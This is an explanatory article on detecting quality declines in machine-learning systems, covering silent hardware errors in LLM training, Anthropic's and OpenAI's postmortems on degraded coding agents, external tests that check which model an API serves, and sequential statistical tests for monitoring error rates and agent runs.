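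Training on many GPUs spreads the error further, because the copies of the model average their gradients. If 999 copies calculate a gradient of 0.01 and one calculates 1,000,000, the average is about 1,000, and all the copies apply it. Their weights still match, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

Developers usually limit the overall size of the gradient, which prevents much of the damage. But Altenbernd and colleagues found that if an error makes the size infinite, the formula that scales the gradient down divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero, so the step's work is lost on every GPU.

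Altenbernd and colleagues also flipped bits during training on a single GPU to measure which errors matter. The 16-bit format they used has one bit for a number's sign, eight (the exponent) for its scale, and seven for its finer detail. Flipping the last detail bit of 0.75 changes it to about 0.754, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 2.55 × 10^38. Only exponent flips had a measurable effect on the loss, and errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass.

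The researchers then trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps, during which a fault occurred about once every 100 steps. The faults set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or roughly 30 to 40 steps per fault. When the researchers repeated any step with a suspicious jump in the size of the weight changes, the loss returned to normal. Checking for these jumps slowed training by about 1%.

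These figures probably overstate the harm from a typical real fault, because the researchers deliberately used high fault rates and injected errors in the most damaging places they had found. They also put the errors into 16-bit matrix multiplication, which still worked on the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested. The results may also overstate how well the repair works, because the researchers switched the fault off while repeating a step. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error in every replay, so repeating a step on the same GPU might reproduce the error.

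Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 faulty machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. On the faulty machines, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical to that on healthy machines, but the weights slowly diverged from those of the models trained on healthy machines.

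The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and the answers from the two groups differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading-comprehension test, and the resulting model scored 0%. The model from a healthy machine scored 91%, and the original model scored 56% before fine-tuning. On two other machines, the loss jumped earlier, and the models had time to recover.

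Meta is more pessimistic and argues that training can't absorb these errors by itself in most realistic scenarios. Ma and colleagues base their milder result on measurements, but they trained on one machine at a time and for far fewer steps than a large commercial run. One of their machines made errors throughout training, yet its loss stayed the same as on a healthy machine, so a normal loss curve isn't good evidence of healthy hardware.

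### Errors while a model is answering

Running a trained model (inference) doesn't normally change its saved weights. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time while three language models, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, worked on 13 tasks. Average accuracy across the three models fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on tasks with longer answers, such as writing code.

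A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of text, at a time. A calculation error directly affects one pass through the model, which may still produce the right token, but if the token is wrong, the rest of the answer builds on it. An error in a stored weight affects every later pass. In one code-writing test, the models scored an average of 42.4% without faults. When errors were introduced while the models processed the question, the average fell to 40.2% for calculation errors and 38.2% for errors in stored weights.

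The effect of a calculation error usually ends with the request, because the system then discards its intermediate results. But a corrupted weight stays in a server's memory until the operator reloads the model, and a defective GPU can repeat the same error. Meta warns that a persistent fault of this kind can affect thousands of users. An agent may also have acted on the wrong answer, for example by deleting a file, and restarting the model won't bring the file back.

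### Why many bit errors do no visible harm

Many bit flips change a number only slightly, such as from 0.75 to 0.754. The model's later layers can shrink the error by rescaling the numbers they receive. Huang and colleagues found that errors in the early and middle layers reduced accuracy only a little. Errors did more harm in the last three or four layers, where little calculation remained to dampen them.

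Picking the token with the highest score, as the models in these tests always did, also removes small errors. If the best token scores 9.1 and the next 6.3, an error of 0.5 in either score doesn't change which token the model picks. On multiple-choice questions, the first token decided the answer, so later errors made almost no difference.

This tolerance makes faults harder to trace during training. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, wrong values appeared inside the model well before the loss changed. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects the loss in only 0.01% of steps, it will contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. The operator then has to find the last good checkpoint, because going back to the most recent one may restore the damage.

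## Why did faults in a running language-model service take weeks to find?

A hosted language model can start giving worse answers even when its weights haven't changed and its chips are working properly. Other software chooses a server for each request, assembles the model's input and picks each token from the model's probabilities. Any of these steps can go wrong without producing an error message.

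Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published reports on two such episodes, one in August and September 2025 and one in March and April 2026. In both, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found all the causes. Most of the faults affected only some requests, and the company rarely tested the conditions in which they appeared. The technical explanations are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them against its server logs.

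### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected different models and platforms at different times.

On 5 August, Anthropic's service began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its servers, sent more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers.

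The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have follow-ups sent there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, go to the wrong pool. If the service routed every request independently, about 330 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If routing were perfectly sticky, average quality would be the same, but eight users would get 50 bad answers each and everyone else would get none.

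About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong pool. Some were affected much more than others, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% for customers who used Claude through Amazon, so they had little reason to complain.

The second fault corrupted token probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits. An answer in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

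Anthropic says this fault affected two Opus models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said it had reversed an update to its serving software for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. The dates match, so Sonnet 4 probably still had the fault for about five days after Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1.

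The third fault had a longer history and was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when a model should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, so two tokens could tie in a 16-bit operation but not in a 32-bit one. When operations gave different results for which token was most probable, that token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

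On 26 August 2025, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but in some configurations it returned completely wrong results. Suppose the candidates for the next token have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the method misses the first, the software picks the second 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time, although the model gave them a combined probability of only 10%.

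The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

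Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, listed the fault as resolved on 9 September. According to the company's later report, the fix didn't reach all of its own service until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September.

### A trade-off, a fault and a costly instruction in 2026

The 2026 episode affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes.

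On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off.

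On 26 March, engineers tried to reduce the processing needed to resume a Claude Code session after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The servers cache their work on a conversation, but they delete the cache after a period of inactivity and then have to process the text again. To shorten that text, the engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

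Instead, the software cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost its reasoning about the current task as well. It kept working without a record of why it had started, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing the cache. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. It fixed the fault on 10 April.

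On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

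| Change | Dates | Days until first fix or reversal | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server pool | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 | Fault |
| Corrupted probabilities (Sonnet 4) | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 | Fault |
| Dropped tokens (Haiku 3.5) | 26 August–4 September 2025 | 9 | Fault exposed by a repair |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | Deliberate trade-off |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | Fault |
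| Word limits | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | Deliberate change with an unexpected cost |

Anthropic knew that lower effort would make some answers worse, and it approved that level of performance. In that respect Claude Code was working as intended, though many users disagreed with the decision. Engineers added the word limits deliberately but didn't expect them to make the code worse, and nobody intended the repeated loss of reasoning.

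### Why users noticed what the tests missed

Before the 2025 episode, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and staged releases, in which a small group gets a new version first. The company says its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent can make a syntax error, read the error message and correct the code. The task still counts as a success, although the user waited longer.

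The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of 500 test tasks. Chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.8 percentage points. If the service misrouted 0.8% of the tasks and the model failed every one of them, the score would fall by only 0.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting even a 3-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require nearly 3,000 tasks per version.

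The routing fault was in the live service, so a larger evaluation wouldn't have found it if that evaluation ran on the correct servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly and in many requests. The routing fault at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and a routine load-balancing change, rather than a new model, made it worse. The loss of reasoning appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, so a tester working through a list of fresh tasks might never trigger it.

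Anthropic says the change behind the lost reasoning passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests and use by its own staff. But many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the problem harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed the model's thinking suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later had Claude review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the mistake but Opus 4.6 didn't. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

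Users had the advantage of numbers, and they worked in long sessions, took breaks and used the product in ways the test designers hadn't covered. They could also compare its work with its work from the week before. But complaints are also noisy, and Willison noted in 2025 that claims of declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

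### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

The 2026 report left many users dissatisfied. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy". He said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security problems and how often it completed its tasks.

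Anthropic denied that it had failed to be transparent and told Nolan that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. Users also suspected that the company was short of computing power and rationing it. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, but in both reports it denied deliberately degrading its models. The change of 4 March is compatible with that denial because it reduced how much thinking Claude Code requested by default without changing the model. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models themselves hadn't caused the problems.

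Some evidence suggests that the report doesn't explain everything. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* covers a complaint by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, who analysed months of logs and dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she found a strong correlation between the decline and a change that hid the model's thinking from users. An engineer on the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, and the correlation alone doesn't disprove that.

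In another post, however, bcherny examined sessions in which the user had kept effort at high throughout. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn, which isn't one of the three causes in Anthropic's report.

### A similar investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, after it launched a new model on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Codex also made more mistakes after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to save space, and users were relying on this feature more often. A fault in the software that controls the format of answers sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence,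 but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as outside customers, and Anthropic decided to do more of this six months later. The team also changed the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. This addresses a problem Anthropic had faced, since it had struggled to connect complaints to causes.

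Even so, the investigation missed a fault, according to Fitch, the developer who reported it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he says that a version released on 1 October 2025 changed the settings passed to other programs that Codex ran on a user's computer. Some of those programs then fell back to other behaviour with no obvious error message. He says the fault appeared only in release versions and on certain setups. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

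### Testing a served model from outside

Customers can check a service for faults without waiting for the provider to investigate, by comparing its answers with reference answers. For a model with published weights, the reference answers can come from a copy that the customer runs. For a closed model such as Claude, they have to come from the same service at an earlier time, so the customer needs to collect them before anything goes wrong.

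A single pair of answers proves little, because a model normally gives different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of answers. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token, and used the average count S to calculate a distance:

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

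If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can mix the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

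With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, such as adding a hidden watermark or storing the weights with fewer bits. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each test cost less than $1. However, different answers aren't necessarily worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with accuracy on a coding test.

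*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much lower detection rates, below 20%, for compressed versions of smaller models. It also reports large differences between services that were supposed to run the same model, even at a reputable provider, because their serving software differed.

Later methods made regular monitoring affordable. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months, requesting one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when a service hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, though one said it regularly changed its systems. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at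 GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace disclosed these probabilities.

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the model's scores for two tokens differ by g, the probability of the higher-scoring one is:

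p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

T is the temperature. If two tokens have exactly the same score, each appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.05, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2 between the scores, the same change would have no visible effect. The researchers found suitable prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those whose answers varied. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

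*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting when a reseller has replaced one model with another. The test asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models tend to pick different answers. It takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Detection rates were high when the reseller replaced the model on every request. But a change of settings could also trigger the test when the model was the same, and the result doesn't show which change caused it.

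All these methods have trouble with a fault that affects only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls partial substitution at a low rate the hard case. If the service routes each request independently, about two requests in a 250-request test would reach Anthropic's wrong server pool at the initial rate of 0.8%, and about 40 would at 16%. With sticky routing, a tester whose requests all went to healthy servers might see nothing wrong, even in the worst hour.

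Some recent tests are designed to catch dishonest resellers rather than accidental faults. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes in reasoning effort because they don't bring a reseller extra profit when customers pay by the token. Such a test isn't designed to detect the change Anthropic made to reasoning effort in March 2026.

None of the one-token tests would have caught the loss of reasoning in Claude Code either, because the API was working normally and the fault appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A customer would have had to run the same realistic tasks regularly in the public version of Claude Code, including some in sessions left idle that long, to catch it. That costs far more than a one-token test. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days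 because it cost $5 a day.

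## How is decline detected when true outcomes are known?

The simplest way to detect a decline is to count recent errors. An operator with a steady supply of labels can calculate the model's error rate on the latest 200 labelled cases and raise an alarm if it reaches a limit. Suppose the operator approved a model with an error rate of up to 15% and sets the limit at 20%, or 40 errors in 200 cases. If the true error rate jumps to 25%, a set of 200 new cases will reach the limit about 96% of the time. If the true rate rises only to 18%, a set of 200 new cases will reach the limit about 26% of the time.

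A model whose error rate is still 15% will also reach 40 errors by chance in about 3.4% of windows. That may be acceptable for a single check, but an operator who checks a fresh window every month has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A window of 50 cases fills four times as fast, but a healthy model reaches the 20% limit in 21% of such windows. Raising the limit to 26% cuts false alarms to 3% of windows, but the monitor then detects a jump to 25% in only about half of windows. To detect decline sooner, the operator usually has to accept more false alarms or collect more labels.

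### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An operator could instead keep every label since launch and run an ordinary significance test whenever a new one arrives. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once, but each extra test raises the overall chance. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that someone who keeps testing will typically get a significant result eventually, even if nothing has changed.

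Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checking with up to 1,000 observations from a process whose average never changed. They used a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports worse results for a rolling significance test, which it describes as the industry default. On two datasets, the test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams without drift.

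One correction divides the 5% allowance among all the planned looks. This controls false alarms, but it ignores the overlap between successive looks, which share nearly all their cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the corrected bounds were looser than necessary, so a monitor based on them would detect a real decline later.

### Testing by betting

A better solution is to use a test designed for continuous checking. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes this as a game in which the tester bets repeatedly against a claim. If the claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

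Here the claim, or null hypothesis, is that the model's error rate is at most 15%. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the rate is really 25%. After each labelled case, the wealth changes as follows:

- after an error, multiply by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67
- after a correct prediction, multiply by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88

If the true rate is exactly 15%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 1:

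0.15 × (0.25/0.15) + 0.85 × (0.75/0.85) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

If the true rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1 and the tester loses money on average.

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. Suppose the tester stops at that point, and let q be the chance that a healthy model ever triggers the alarm. Fair or losing bets can't raise the expected wealth above the initial 1. Because wealth can't be negative, the expected wealth is also at least 20 × q, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds for the whole test, however often the operator looks. It requires that the next case has at most a 15% chance of being an error, whatever has happened so far.

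The detection delay depends on how fast the wealth grows. Because the wealth is a product, the useful measure is the average of its logarithm. If the true error rate is 25%, the average growth per case is:

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.15) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.85) ≈ 0.0338

Dividing the logarithm of 20, about 3.00, by 0.0338 gives roughly 89 labelled cases. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average delay. The actual average is slightly longer than 89 because the wealth usually jumps past 20 rather than landing exactly on it.

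Small declines take much longer to detect. If the true rate is 18%, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 0.18/0.15 after an error and by 0.82/0.85 after a correct prediction. The average growth is only about 0.0034 per case, so the alarm takes roughly 890 cases to sound. With the original bet on 25%, the wealth grows in the long run only if the true rate is above about 19.7%. At 18% it would tend to shrink, and the alarm would probably never sound.

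The operator doesn't know the new error rate in advance, but can split the starting wealth between bets on different rates. With half on 25% and half on 18%, the winning half has to grow 40-fold to bring the total to 20. That takes roughly 109 cases if the true rate is 25% and 1,100 if it is 18%, so covering both rates adds only a modest number of cases. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adjust the bets as the data come in, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier cases.

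Constant checking can require less data on average than a single test. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either coin for the other. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that can stop early in favour of either coin needs about 140 on average.

### When the decline starts later

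The 89-case figure assumes the model was already making too many errors when the test began. If the model works well for its first 1,000 cases, the tester's wealth will typically shrink to less than a trillionth of its starting value of 1. If the error rate then jumps to 25%, the tester will need about 880 more cases just to get back to 1.

Change detectors avoid this by disregarding the good period. A standard one, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), amounts to resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so evidence starts accumulating soon after the decline begins. But with repeated resets, even a healthy model will eventually set off the alarm, so the 5% lifetime guarantee no longer holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result of Lorden's that gives a different guarantee. An alarm level of 20 ensures an average of at least 20 cases before a false alarm, which is far too few for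 most operators. A level of 10,000 ensures an average of at least 10,000 cases, but detection takes longer.

| True error rate after the change | Cases to reach 20 | Cases to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 890 | 2,750 |
| 20% | 330 | 1,020 |
| 25% | 89 | 270 |
| 35% | 25 | 75 |

These are approximate averages for a bet that happens to match the new rate. The alarm level in the last column is 500 times higher, but the delay is only about three times as long, because wealth grows exponentially once the bet is winning.

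Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, are simpler. The operator plots the error rate of each batch and raises an alarm if one is more than, say, three standard deviations above normal. For batches of 200 cases and a normal rate of 15%, that limit is about 22.6%. If the error rate rose to 25%, about three in four batches would trigger an alarm, but at 18% only about 4% would, because the chart compares each batch with the limit separately.

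CUSUM does better with small, lasting declines because it adds up evidence across batches. It still works best when the error rate jumps from one level to another. If the rate rises from 15% by one percentage point a month, new results will tend to lower the score of a CUSUM set to detect a rise to 25% for nearly five months. In *Who Drifted*, a related detector called Page–Hinkley kept false alarms within the limit but missed a subtle change, and it needed extra data for calibration. A betting test detected the change in the same data without calibration.

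### Alarms for harmful changes only

Podkopaev and Ramdas, like Nguyen and colleagues, want an alarm only when a change does harm. Their test tracks risk, the average loss per case. If each error counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the risk is the error rate. Operators can use other measures with a fixed range, such as the squared error of a predicted probability, which is sensitive to calibration.

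The operator first measures the model's risk on labelled cases from before deployment and calculates an upper bound for it, to allow for chance in the sample. In one of the researchers' simulations, 1,000 cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The operator then chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points. As new labels arrive, the software calculates a lower bound for the risk since deployment, using a method that stays valid under continuous checking. The alarm sounds when:

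lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

If the measured error rate were 15%, the right-hand side would be 22.5%. The alarm would go off only after strong evidence that the rate was above 22.5%, so a lasting rise to 20% would probably never trigger it. An operator who can't accept a 20% error rate needs a smaller tolerance or a larger initial sample.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and shifted others sideways. Only shifting consistently did serious harm to the network's accuracy, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A detector that reacted to any visible change would have raised alarms for blurs and zigzags even when they did no serious harm.

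They also examined conformal test martingales, which use betting to test whether new labelled cases still follow the same pattern as earlier ones. Sharp changes were the only ones these detectors caught consistently, and they behaved much the same during slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless. Over time, they can also come to treat the new conditions as normal.

Risk tracking can be slow too. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied it to an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures, with one labelled picture per step. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600, but the alarm came at about step 800, even though they had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Adding machine-generated labels to the true ones brought the alarm forward to about step 760.

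Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a model's error rate is 15% for the first 10,000 cases and 25% after that. The overall average won't reach 20% until another 10,000 cases have passed. An operator who runs the test for years should restart it regularly or combine it with a change detector. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a detector for harmful rises in risk whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises.

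### Labels that arrive late or change with use

Measuring detection delay in labelled cases can understate how long it lasts. Suppose a hospital model makes ten predictions a day about readmission within 30 days. Collecting 89 labels takes nine days of patients plus the 30-day wait, so the alarm comes about 39 days after the error rate jumps to 25%. If the error rate rises to 18%, the alarm takes about four months. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test accepts labels in late batches, but neither it nor any other statistical method can use outcomes before they occur.

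Late labels can also bias the result. If the model rates a patient as low-risk and the patient returns on day three, the hospital learns of the error that day, but it can't confirm that a low-risk rating was correct until day 30. An operator who scores cases as soon as the outcome is known will therefore see too many errors of this kind at first. It's safer to wait until 30 days have passed for every patient in a group and then score them all together.

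Acting on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used as labels. In the earlier example, staff treated 100 patients flagged as high-risk, and 30 deteriorated instead of the 60 who would have without treatment. The operator would count 70 false alarms instead of 40, and a betting test could signal that the model had got worse even though its predictions had helped staff prevent 30 patients from deteriorating.

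In other cases, acting on a prediction means the true outcome is never known. A bank that blocks a payment may not find out whether it was fraudulent. If the model starts blocking twice as many honest customers, an error rate based on completed payments won't show the increase.

A hold-out set avoids both problems, as long as the software stores its scores for these cases and nobody acts on them. But a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a month and holds out 2% of them gets only 200 labels a month from the set. Detecting a jump to 25% would take about two weeks of patients, and detecting a rise to 18% four and a half months, plus the wait for outcomes in both cases.

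### Small groups and flawed baselines

A decline in a small group can take a long time to show up in an average. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to a group whose error rate rises from 15% to 35%, while the rate for other patients stays at 15%. The overall rate rises only to 17%, and even the best betting-based test of that rate would need about 2,000 patients to detect the change. A separate test for the group would need about 25 of its members, or roughly 250 patients overall.

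Running many tests brings back the problem of false alarms. If an operator monitors 20 groups and allows each test a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can raise each alarm level from 20 to 400. The test for the affected group would then need about 49 members, or 490 patients overall, which is still far fewer than monitoring the average would need. For a group that makes up only 1% of patients, the test would need about 4,900 patients overall. Operators therefore have to choose which groups to monitor, preferably before a decline, and accept slow detection for the smallest ones.

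A monitor that looks for a rise in errors also needs a sound baseline. If the developer measured the original error rate on unusually easy cases, the alarm may go off soon after launch although nothing has changed. The model is worse than the operator believed, but an engineer who looks for drift won't find any. If the model was already poor when the developer measured it, as the image detector in Singh and colleagues' tool was when it did no better than chance on screenshots, the alarm may never go off. The upper bound in risk tracking doesn't solve these problems, because it allows for chance in the initial sample but not for unrepresentative cases or wrong labels.

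Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method also works with a fixed limit, for example by raising an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%. The operator of a system that can hurt people should set such a limit, based on what the task requires, as well as testing for decline.

### Monitoring language-model agents

The operator of an agent that takes many steps to finish a task may want a warning before the run ends. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test for this. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. The test then compares how likely those scores would be in a failing run with how likely they would be in a successful one. The multipliers in the betting example are ratios of the same kind, since an error has a probability of 0.25 under one hypothesis and 0.15 under the other.

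Nobody knows the true probabilities for an agent, so the researchers estimated them from earlier runs with known outcomes, then set the alarm level using separate successful runs. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), this weakens the guarantee, which holds only with high probability over the choice of earlier runs. To be 95% sure that the test will stop at most 5% of successful runs, an operator needs at least 59 successful runs to set the level. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

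Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and three agents. It caught more failing runs and controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried. On one dataset, stopping runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that new successful runs resemble the earlier ones, so the false-alarm rate may change if the tasks or the verifier change.

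*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor trained only on healthy runs. It predicts the agent's next step from the text so far, the model's uncertainty about its tokens and a record of the agent's actions. When an agent goes wrong gradually, each step can still look normal compared with the one before, so the monitor uses CUSUM to add up small, persistent deviations.

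Both methods evaluate a single run. To detect an agent's decline over weeks, the operator can treat each finished run as one labelled case and apply the betting test to the failure rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outputs may depend on earlier ones, so the monitor may need to test for a change in what normally follows them. A fixed baseline may also be unsuitable for agents that learn during use.

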